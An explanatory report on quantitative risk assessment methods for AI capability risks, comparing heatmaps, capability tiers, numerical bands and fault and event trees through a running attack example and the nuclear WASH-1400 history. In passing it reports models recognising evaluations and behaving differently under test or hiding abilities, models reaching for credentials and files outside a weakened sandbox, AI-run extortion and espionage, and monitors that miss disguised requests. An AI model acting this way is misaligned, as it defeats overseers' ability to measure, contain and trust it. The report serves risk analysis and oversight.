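# Quantitative risk assessment methods for capability risks from adaptive AI systems

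## What has to be estimated, and what makes AI systems hard to assess

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating in numbers how likely harms are and how large they would be. Its main techniques come from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, and banks, insurers and chemical manufacturers use versions of them today. Regulators have begun to expect something similar from companies that build advanced AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from their models, using methods that are at least state of the art. The code does not specify the methods, so a score, a grid or a probability distribution would all satisfy it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus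 on what the state of the art is.

Capability risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that an AI system's abilities make possible, whether people misuse those abilities or the system itself acts harmfully. Such risk is hard to estimate for any new technology with a short record of accidents. AI systems are also hard to assess because they are adaptive, meaning that their behaviour, abilities and surroundings change after an assessment, partly in response to it or to the safeguards that follow from it.

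### Risk as a list of scenarios

Much of the field starts from a definition by two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of the damage x. The risk is the whole table:

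R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence", as people often shorten it, because multiplying the two loses information. A 1 percent chance each year of losing $2.4 billion and a certain loss of $24 million every year have the same product, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. To preserve the difference, an analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. Plotting these running totals gives a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. The expected loss is the mean of that curve.

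Risk in this sense also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that his enemies had put a rattlesnake in it. An estimate can therefore change because the world has changed or because somebody has learned something, and with AI systems both happen at once.

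The definition allows for two different kinds of uncertainty. The first is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a risk model whose form the analyst assumes is correct. Kaplan and Garrick handle it by imagining an experiment in which someone takes the same course of action many times and counts how often scenario i occurs. That count gives a frequency. Since nobody has run the experiment, the analyst draws a probability curve over the values the frequency might have. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, still considered this "probability of frequency" format the most general and most useful way to express likelihood.

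Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the risk model has the right events and links. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, worried less about the scenarios it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism and proposed adding an "other" category for all unlisted scenarios. Its probability need not be a pure guess, because there is always one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in that category has happened so far.

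That evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. If an event has not occurred in T years, and the analyst started with no view about its frequency, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that it happens less than about 3/T times a year. After 1,000 reactor-years, the upper limit is about 0.003 events per reactor-year. After three years of experience with a class of AI model, the limit is about one event a year, which rules out very little. Even those three years count only if the next model resembles the earlier ones. The calculation also puts no limit on how severe the unlisted event would be.

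*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows, from approximation error, which comes from the simplified form of the model and which more data does not reduce.

### Why a benchmark score is not a risk estimate

Most published numbers about dangerous AI abilities are benchmark scores, which are results on a standard set of test tasks. BountyBench, for example, contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the model being tested has to detect, exploit or patch them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives 12.5 percent as the top score for the leading systems of its time. Newer models will do better, but their scores will still be shares of tasks,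 which do not measure the number of attackers, their attempts per year or the resulting losses.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which is the source of danger. In their notation, a hazard is the risk table without the probability column. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. Touzet and colleagues apply this distinction to AI by treating capabilities as sources of risk and capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

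What else has to go in is clear from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who work at the research organisation SaferAI. They build each risk model from four quantities:

- the number of actors who carry out a given type of attack;
- the attempts each actor makes in a year;
- the probability of success at each step of the attack;
- the damage from each success.

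They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate the uplift, which is the increase in success, speed or reach that AI brings. Benchmarks can help with the second estimate, but someone must still judge what a given score implies for each quantity. In the companion study on cyberattacks, the team pairs each quantity with the most relevant test, such as a coding benchmark for writing malware, and uses the hardest task a model can solve as a proxy for its general level. The team also assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, so the calculation makes no allowance for safeguards.

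*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which surveys the main hacking benchmarks, likewise treats them as complementary evidence about ability and explicitly not as an estimate of how often real incidents will occur.

Measuring capabilities still has some value because a company can do it before release, when no harm has yet happened, and because a model that is useless at a step adds nothing to the attacker's chances there. The Commission's code partly reflects this reasoning. It requires an estimate of probability and severity, but it also has companies define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. Once a model can do the step, however, a capability score cannot distinguish a yearly loss of $24 million from one of $240 million. Aviation, by contrast, has a threshold on risk itself. Murray and colleagues note that the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and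 landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

### Four kinds of change

Most risk assessment methods rely on some combination of three assumptions. The first is fixed structure, which means that the list of events and the links between them is complete enough to stay as it is. The second is stationarity, which means that the process that produced past data will also produce future data. The third is reliable measurement, which means that a test result reflects what the system will do in use. Adaptive AI systems make all three less likely to hold, and the remedy depends on which one fails.

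AI systems change most obviously when developers train them further, connect them to new tools, let them compute for longer before answering, or replace them with new versions. The assumption of stationarity, that success rates stay constant, then fails because the old rates describe the earlier system. New tools can also make the structure of the risk model incomplete by opening a route to harm that the assessor had no reason to include. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, and therefore find conventional calculations, such as the mean time between failures of a component, insufficient.

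Attackers and defenders adjust too, even while the AI model stays the same. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. A simple risk model treats every attempt as independent, with the same odds of success, but attackers learn from their first hundred failures before they make the next attempt. If each of 100 attempts has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 9.5 percent. If lessons from the first 50 raise the odds to 0.4 percent for the other 50, that probability rises to 22 percent. Defenders learn as well, so the simple model can also overestimate the risk. In both cases, its assumptions of stationarity (constant odds) and independence between attempts fail.

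Such shifts can be quick. The white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) describes two investigations by the AI company Anthropic. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, with a human still heavily involved in directing the work. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations in an espionage campaign. An analyst who had estimated the pace of attacks from the first case, where a person's working hours limited it, would have had the wrong figure within months. Two incidents don't establish a trend, but they suggest that yearly reviews may be too infrequent.

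According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as evaluations and to behave differently from how they would on similar tasks in real use. This biases the results, so repeating a test narrows the error bars without correcting the estimate. Even when a model behaves normally under test, evaluators may fail to draw out everything it can do, so Jackson and colleagues treat test results as lower bounds on ability. In its code, the Commission tells companies to match the effort that real misusers would make and to minimise deception by the model during testing. This is sensible, but it doesn't give the assessor a figure for the error that remains.

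Finally, a risk model with a fixed structure does not cover new uses of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists missed risks from new domains and novel tasks among the known limits of benchmarks. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI systems can themselves create paths to failure that standard diagrams of event sequences do not contain. Analysts have to add these paths to the diagrams, because adjusting the existing probabilities will not reveal them.

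The European code at least requires companies to allow for estimates going out of date. They must add a safety margin that accounts for later capability gains, weak testing and safeguards that people get around. They must also revise their report to the regulator when the model, its tools or its uses change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The code does not set the size of the margin. For a drifting success rate, companies could perhaps estimate it from past drift, but it is much harder to see how they could estimate it for a scenario missing from the list.

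### The claim to be tested

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks over heatmaps, fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation. These networks are graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and analysts can update them when evidence arrives. The researchers judge that a heatmap, a grid of likelihood and severity categories rated from low to high, depends on subjective interpretation and is too coarse to track small shifts in capability. Fault trees, diagrams that work back from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes behind it, are often limited by a static structure. Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly samples uncertain inputs at random to produce a spread of results, typically needs established historical data.

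These suspicions are reasonable, and developers choosing a method will often encounter them. But Jackson and colleagues give each rival method only one sentence, and they do not run a common case through all four methods to see which estimate is most reliable. They openly acknowledge weaknesses in their own candidate. Practical networks often reduce each step to success or failure, there may be too little data to fill a complex one, and no objective dataset exists to validate the result.

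Other specialists dispute at least one of the verdicts. Touzet and colleagues list Monte Carlo simulation as a way to cope with scarce data, because experts can supply the input distributions where records are missing. Murray and colleagues use it this way. Jackson and colleagues would also fill gaps in a Bayesian network with expert opinion, so scarce data may be about equally a drawback for both methods. The two methods also aren't really alternatives, since Murray's team describes its cyber models as Monte Carlo work, while Jackson and colleagues cite the same models as a demonstration of Bayesian networks.

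A static structure is a fixed list of events and links, which new evidence can re-weight but not extend. The complaint about static structure applies to Bayesian networks as well as fault trees, because a network's structure stays fixed until somebody redraws it. Jackson and colleagues accept that analysts must regularly review a network's structure as well as its parameters.

### The running example

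Comparing the methods requires a case that all of them can use, and the one here is invented and deliberately abstract. Attackers with access to an AI model make 200 attempts a year at some harmful goal (for example, twenty groups making ten attempts each). An attempt has three steps and fails if any step fails. The first step succeeds with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.4 if the first succeeds, and the third with probability 0.3 if the first two succeed. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, which gives an expected 12 successes a year. Each success costs the victims $2 million, so the expected loss is $24 million a year.

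Then the developer releases a new model that is better at the third step. The probability of that step rises to 0.6, and each success now does twice the damage.

| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 200 |
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Step 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Success per attempt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Successes a year | 12 | 24 |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $4 million |
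| Expected loss a year | $24 million | $96 million |

The expected loss has quadrupled, but a benchmark for the third step would show at most a doubling, and a benchmark for the other two steps would show no change. Attackers encouraged by their results might also raise the 200, and defenders might lower the 0.4. If the old model had hidden its ability during testing, evaluators would have recorded 0.3 when the true figure was already 0.6, and the real expected loss before the release would have been $48 million. A new use of the model would need a separate chain with its own attempts, steps and losses.

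The example is simpler than any real case. It assumes that each step either succeeds or fails, that every success has the same cost, and that all the inputs are known. The $24 million is also only the mean of a risk curve, so it does not show how much worse than average a bad year could be.

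## Heatmaps, capability tiers and order-of-magnitude bands

To build a heatmap, an analyst divides likelihood and severity into a few bands each and rates every combination from low to high, usually in green, yellow and red. Each risk goes into the cell that matches its two bands, and managers look at the red cells first. The grid below is for the running example, in which attackers succeed 12 times a year at a cost of $2 million each time before the new model's release, and 24 times a year at $4 million each time afterwards.

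| Successes a year | Under $1 million each | $1–10 million each | $10–100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,000 | Low | Medium | High |
| 10–100 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Under 10 | Low | Low | Low |

The risk falls into the middle cell both before and after the release, although the expected loss rises from $24 million to $96 million a year. That cell covers 10 to 100 successes a year at $1 million to $10 million each, so two risks with the same rating can differ a hundredfold in annual loss, from $10 million to $1 billion. Even a far better model would probably leave the risk in the same row, because with 200 attempts a year and a first step that works half the time, attackers reach 100 successes only if the second and third steps never fail.

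The heatmap is too sensitive when a risk is close to a cell border. If the old rate had been 9 successes a year, the risk would have started in the bottom row with a low rating, and a doubling to 18 would have made it medium. So the smallest change in risk that a heatmap can show depends on where the risk sits in its cell.

### How heatmaps misrank risks

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the standard critique, finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent.

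In a simple heatmap with four cells, probability and damage each run from 0 to 1, with a border at 0.5, and risk is their product. The cell where both are high is red, the cell where both are low is green, and the other two are yellow. Every red risk is at least 0.25 and every green risk is at most 0.25, so a red hazard always belongs above a green one. The colours can't reliably rank any other pair, because two hazards of the same colour get no order and a yellow hazard's risk can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with both red and green. If hazards are spread evenly across this grid, only one pair in eight consists of a red and a green. That share varies with the grid and with where the hazards fall.

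On the four-cell grid, three in eight pairs of hazards share a colour and stay unranked. The colours rank the other five, and for evenly spread hazards only about 8 percent of those rankings are wrong, which is respectable for such a crude tool.

The 8 percent figure depends on the assumption that probability and damage are unrelated, but often frequent harms tend to be small and large ones rare. Suppose that the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with probability 0.65 and damage 0.1 is yellow, and its risk is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for each is green, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as much. The same reversal occurs for every yellow and green pair on that line, so ranking them by colour is always wrong, while ranking them at random would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for negatively correlated risks. AI misuse may well follow this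 pattern, with many frauds that each do little damage and a few attacks that do a great deal.

Two hazards are enough to produce the error on the grid for the running example:

- A fraud scheme succeeds 11 times a year and costs $1.1 million each time. Its expected loss is $12.1 million, and its rating is medium.
- An extortion scheme succeeds 9 times a year and costs $9 million each time. Its expected loss is $81 million, and its rating is low.

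Recolouring the cells does not solve the problem, and Cox showed that there is little freedom to do it. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through his proof, lists three conditions for a sensible colouring. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A risk that grows in both probability and damage must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. Equal risks should have the same colour, but Cox requires this only for red and green because no grid can achieve it everywhere.

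These modest conditions rule out nearly every way of colouring the grid. A line of equal expected loss slopes downward, so it cuts through cells instead of following their horizontal and vertical borders. If a red cell shared a border with a green one, some risks in the green cell would have a higher expected loss than some in the red cell, which would break the first condition. Red cells cannot appear in the bottom row or the left column either, because those cells contain risks close to zero. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, the only pattern left is the one in the table above. Even a grid that obeys all of Cox's rules puts the fraud and extortion schemes in the wrong order.

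### The case for using them anyway

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but still recommends matrices. He sees them as a way to run a workshop and sort a long list of risks. Arguing about where a risk belongs is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. A risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth.

He sets three conditions. The team must state each risk precisely, including the consequence, asset, source and event, because "compromise of sensitive information" could mean foreign espionage or a briefcase stolen from a car. It must define the likelihood and severity levels explicitly. It must also rank possible controls and estimate their costs and benefits, so that nobody allocates money by colour alone. In his example, assessors call a minor slip in an office kitchen unlikely, then raise its likelihood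 by one level after finding more than seven such incidents in ten years of records. In the comments on Eight to Late, Glen Alleman describes a crewed spaceflight programme where engineers similarly define all five levels on each axis in technical terms for each class of risk.

Talbot's defence of heatmaps is convincing for sorting risks that differ by a factor of a thousand. His claim that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs is less convincing, because multiplying successes by losses is enough to put $24 million and $96 million in the right order. The inputs may be poor, but the heatmap relies on the same inputs. Once a team has the monetary estimate that Talbot asks for, it has little need for the colours except to present the result.

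Talbot suggests entering very different losses as separate risks, but this can also backfire. Suppose nine successes in ten cost $0.5 million and the tenth costs $15.5 million, so the average is still $2 million. Before the release, the cheaper successes happen 10.8 times a year and the expensive ones 1.2 times, and both get a low rating on the grid above. The expected loss is still $24 million a year, but the grid now shows two low risks instead of one medium risk.

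Talbot adds that a matrix contains no timeframe and can oversimplify risks that change almost overnight. Both limitations are serious for adaptive systems. He suggests connecting each risk's past and present positions on the chart with an arrow. In the running example, an assessor who recorded only the cell could not draw that arrow.

### Capability tiers and verbal ratings

AI companies mostly use capability tiers, which are coarser than heatmaps. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls a model's capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known types and CB-2 for help with novel ones. These tiers are closer to a single axis than to a grid, and they have the same gaps as a benchmark score. Wisakanto and colleagues object that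 they reduce complex scenarios to a few simplified categories, and that the companies' policies lack quantifiable thresholds to prevent loose interpretation.

A test of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how much capability can change within a tier. Teams of specialists used the model to work on biological problems, and graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the results without it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate of 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic left both models below CB-2. Mowshowitz, a commentator, agrees with that decision because no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but he wants to know what result would have triggered the tier. He also doubts that this kind of testing will catch a sudden jump in advance.

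Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited the lack of a sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. In November, he pointed to an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and potentially up to 3. Because that range includes values below and above a doubling, a yes-or-no tier fits it poorly. A probability distribution would show how much of the range lies above a doubling.

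Anthropic also publishes verbal ratings of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated this risk as very low for Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again gave a very low rating, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic needed these qualifiers because the risk had risen but was still in the same category.

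In August the rating rose to low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty, following disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore combines the size of the risk with the company's uncertainty about it, which Kaplan and Garrick's probability curves show separately. By contrast, the rating for automated research stayed at low even though Anthropic had become less confident in it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page document. Anthropic's confidence fell because its models had largely saturated the best tests.

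Mythos 5.2 kept the low rating for misalignment in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report. This more than twelvefold improvement on a relevant test did not change the rating, so somebody who reads only the rating cannot know that anything improved. There may be good reasons for leaving the rating unchanged. The test covers only one kind of behaviour, and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its good conduct weaker evidence.

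Verbal likelihoods also make the underlying argument hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 percent and 70 percent gets a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe by this route. Another reader could just as reasonably take them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent and get 2.25 percent, more than seven times as much.

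Outsiders can still examine the reasoning behind a rating. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this rating, and found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis. But because the report gave no number, the reviewers could not say whether the estimate was off by a factor of two or a hundred.

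### Expert grids and the European code

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have applied a severity and likelihood grid to AI as a whole. They ran a Delphi survey, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see the group's replies in between. According to MIT's *Severity & Concern*, the panel judged the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. The resulting chart places each risk by its expected severity and its likelihood of significant harm, and a line connects its positions in the two scenarios. The survey also covered the vulnerability of 14 industry sectors, according to MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Heatmap*.

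Comparing two futures improves on a static grid because it shows what the experts think safeguards would achieve. The summary score is less useful because it averages severity on a scale from 1 to 5, so a risk with equal chances of being negligible or catastrophic scores 3, the same as one that is certain to be moderate. If each level stood for ten times the harm of the level below, the expected harm of the first risk would be 50 times that of the second. MIT also displays the full distributions, which are a better guide because they preserve this difference. The survey can help a regulator decide which kinds of risk to study, but it provides little information about a particular model, and the chart will not reflect a new release until someone surveys the experts again.

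The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) accepts nearly all of these formats. Companies' estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical"; a cell described in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"; and a cell with percentages and amounts in euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the rules on risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice. This is fair to the extent that the code makes companies address probability as well as capability. But a company could put the running example in the same verbal cell before and after the release and still be using an accepted format, though the code separately requires state-of-the-art methods.

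The code sets stricter requirements for capability tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give this estimate as a time range or probability distribution, and must justify it by stating its assumptions and uncertainties. A regulator may therefore receive a dated forecast of the next dangerous capability and a one-word estimate of the harm it could do.

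### Bands with numbers on them

Wisakanto and colleagues propose keeping simple categories but giving them numerical bounds. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an engineering method that combines event sequences with probabilities and consequences, and provide a workbook for carrying it out. They consider a precise probability unrealistic where no accident statistics exist, so they ask assessors for an order of magnitude instead. For instance, an assessor might put the chance of some harm between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and choose its severity from a table with concrete reference points.

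Before estimating anything, the assessors search for hazards using a taxonomy that starts from four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, its affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society it could affect. Each aspect branches through further levels down to individual hazards. These lowest entries are only examples, and assessors must add hazards that fit the system they are assessing. They can draw on existing catalogues. For example, the phishing entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of hacking techniques, might suggest a hazard involving personalised messages written by AI.

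In bottleneck analysis, one of the search techniques, the assessor raises one aspect to its maximum plausible level, keeps the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. An assessor could do a similar analysis of the three steps in the running example before the release. The yearly total would rise from 12 successes to 24 if the first step always succeeded, to 30 if the second did, and to 40 if the third did. The assessor would then know in advance to worry most about an improvement in the third step. Wisakanto and colleagues also have assessors examine combinations of aspects, which matters a great deal here because perfecting the second and third steps together gives 100 successes.

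For each hazard, the assessors trace the pathway from the system to the eventual harm, estimate its likelihood and severity, and record their evidence, assumptions and doubts at every step. The workbook then combines the results into a report card that shows risk levels overall and by category. Wisakanto and colleagues give up depth for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That choice is defensible for a technology whose worst hazards may not have been identified yet, but the overall risk levels still leave out any hazard that the search misses.

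Unlike verbal ratings such as "medium", numerical bands can be shown to be wrong. Suppose an assessor predicts 10 to 100 successful attacks a year and investigators find only three. If the true rate were 10 and successes happened independently, the probability of three or fewer in a year would be about 1 percent. Either the band was too high or the investigators missed most of the successful attacks. Bands are also useful when data are scarce, because experts who cannot choose between 4 percent and 7 percent may still agree that the figure is between 1 and 10 percent.

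The bands become very wide when assessors multiply them. Suppose they know only that there are 100 to 1,000 attempts a year, that each has a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and that a success costs $1 million to $10 million. The expected annual loss is then between $1 million and $1 billion. That range includes the true figure of $24 million, but also almost any figure that would lead to a different decision.

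The new model's release does change the tenfold bands in this case, though mostly by luck. The success rate per attempt rises from 6 to 12 percent, which puts it in the next band and raises the range for the expected loss to between $10 million and $10 billion. A doubling of the success rate therefore appears as a tenfold shift. If the release had raised the rate from 2 to 8 percent instead, attackers would have succeeded four times as often, but the band would not have changed. Assessors can reduce this problem by recording a dated best guess inside each band for comparison at the next assessment. Narrower bands would also help, but only where the evidence is good enough to choose between them.

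## Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree splits a scenario into the events behind it, instead of assigning the whole scenario to one grid cell or numerical band. Analysts start with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and keep dividing its causes until they reach events whose probabilities someone can measure or at least judge. They then use these probabilities to calculate the probability of the top event.

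### Gates and cut sets

Two kinds of logic gate connect the events. An AND gate means that every event below it has to happen, and an OR gate means that one of them is enough. For independent events, the formulas are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The output probability of an OR gate is 1 minus the probability that none of its input events happens. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.1, the output probability is 0.01 for an AND gate and 0.19 for an OR gate.

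In a power station, the events are mostly equipment failures. In the running example they are the attacker's three steps, and since an attempt fails if any step fails, the tree needs only an AND gate:

```
Attempt succeeds (0.06)
└── AND
    ├── Step 1 succeeds (0.5)
    ├── Step 2 succeeds, given step 1 (0.4)
    └── Step 3 succeeds, given steps 1 and 2 (0.3)
```

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The product would be wrong if the analyst had taken the 0.3 from a test on attackers in general, since those who get through two steps are probably more skilled than average.

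A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. Touzet and colleagues suggest prioritizing these sets when deciding what to quantify and what to prevent. The tree above has only one, which contains all three steps, so completely blocking any one step stops every attack.

The new model's release left the heatmap unchanged but doubles the tree's result from 0.06 to 0.12. Even a rise from 0.3 to 0.31 in the third step would change the result from 0.06 to 0.062. The tree is therefore as fine-grained as its inputs, which can make a rough estimate look precise.

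An event tree works forward from an initiating event, here the start of an attempt, and splits at each step into success and failure. Each path through the tree has its own probability and consequences.

| Path | Probability before the release | Attempts a year before | Attempts a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| Passes step 1, fails at step 2 | 0.30 | 60 | 60 |
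| Passes steps 1 and 2, fails at step 3 | 0.14 | 28 | 16 |
| Passes all three | 0.06 | 12 | 24 |

This layout can include partial harm. If each attempt that failed at the last step cost the victim $100,000 to clean up, these failed attempts would add $2.8 million a year before the release and $1.6 million after it. A fault tree for successful attacks would leave that cost out.

Engineers often combine the two diagrams. An event tree sets out the course of an accident, and a fault tree at each branch gives the probability that a safety system fails there. A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram of people losing control of a powerful AI agent, with red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as a barrier on the left and an internationally coordinated shutdown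 as a barrier on the right.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards underestimates the risk when one event can defeat several of them at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose a developer adds a filter that screens requests and a monitor that reads the answers, and each misses 10 percent of harmful exchanges. If their misses were independent, only 1 percent would get past both. But a disguised request may well produce an answer that is also disguised, so the monitor is more likely to miss what the filter missed. If the monitor misses 30 percent of the harmful exchanges that get past the filter, 3 percent of all harmful exchanges get past both, three times as many as if the misses were independent.

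### The cost of a missing branch

Now suppose that, instead of improving the third step, a new model gives attackers a way around the second and third steps that works with probability 0.2. They still need the first step, and the old route remains open. The correct tree has an OR gate that the earlier one lacked:

```
Attempt succeeds (0.148)
└── AND
    ├── Step 1 succeeds (0.5)
    └── OR (0.296)
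        ├── Steps 2 and 3 both succeed (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12)
        └── Bypass works (0.2)
```

If the bypass and the old route succeed or fail independently, the probability of success per attempt is 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.12)(1 − 0.2)] = 0.148, about 2.5 times the old tree's 0.06. With 200 attempts a year and a loss of $2 million per success, the expected annual loss rises from $24 million to $59 million.

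Better estimates of the old numbers would not reveal the missing route, since 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 could all be exactly right. Monte Carlo simulation, which samples the numbers from ranges, would produce a spread of results but would still leave the route out.

The omission also leads to bad advice about defences. There are now two minimal cut sets, one with the three original steps and the other with the first step and the bypass, and only the first step is in both. Blocking the second step, which reduces the risk to zero in the old tree, still leaves a success rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 20 successes a year. That is more than the 12 a year that attackers managed before the bypass existed.

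Counting successful attacks could show that something was wrong with the tree. Investigators would expect to find about 30 a year instead of the predicted 12, a gap that chance would almost never produce. But an analyst who trusted the tree's structure could make it fit by raising the probability of the third step from 0.3 to 0.74, and would then recommend stronger defences at a step that many attackers now skip. For a catastrophe expected less than once a decade, analysts would have no such count to reveal the error.

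### The nuclear record

Nuclear power has a long record from which to judge how much such omissions matter. According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the plan had persuaded Hanauer, but he still asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

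The study team wanted to estimate the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel melts, but no commercial reactor had had one. So the team divided the plant into subsystems and looked for failure data on each, often from outside the nuclear industry. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the resulting estimate as about five accidents per thousand years for a fleet of 100 reactors, or one per 20,000 reactor-years.

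The NRC appointed an outside group to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds, a factor of five, were too narrow. The study team had examined only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut the risk of one type of accident tenfold.

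Common-cause failure was a particular weakness. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. It put the probability for a single rod at 1 in 10,000. If rods failed independently, the probability of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affected all three rods, it would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million, about a thousand times more, and wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

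Operating data were more useful than the formula. Operators testing a reactor in Germany had once found its emergency shutdown system inoperable. NRC staff used that failure and 659 reactor-years of experience to estimate a failure rate, which Lewis and colleagues put at four to five times the study's estimate.

Lewis and colleagues also argued that the trees cannot include every accident sequence, so analysts have to show that the missing ones add little to the total risk. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown how hard that is. It disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, yet a reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

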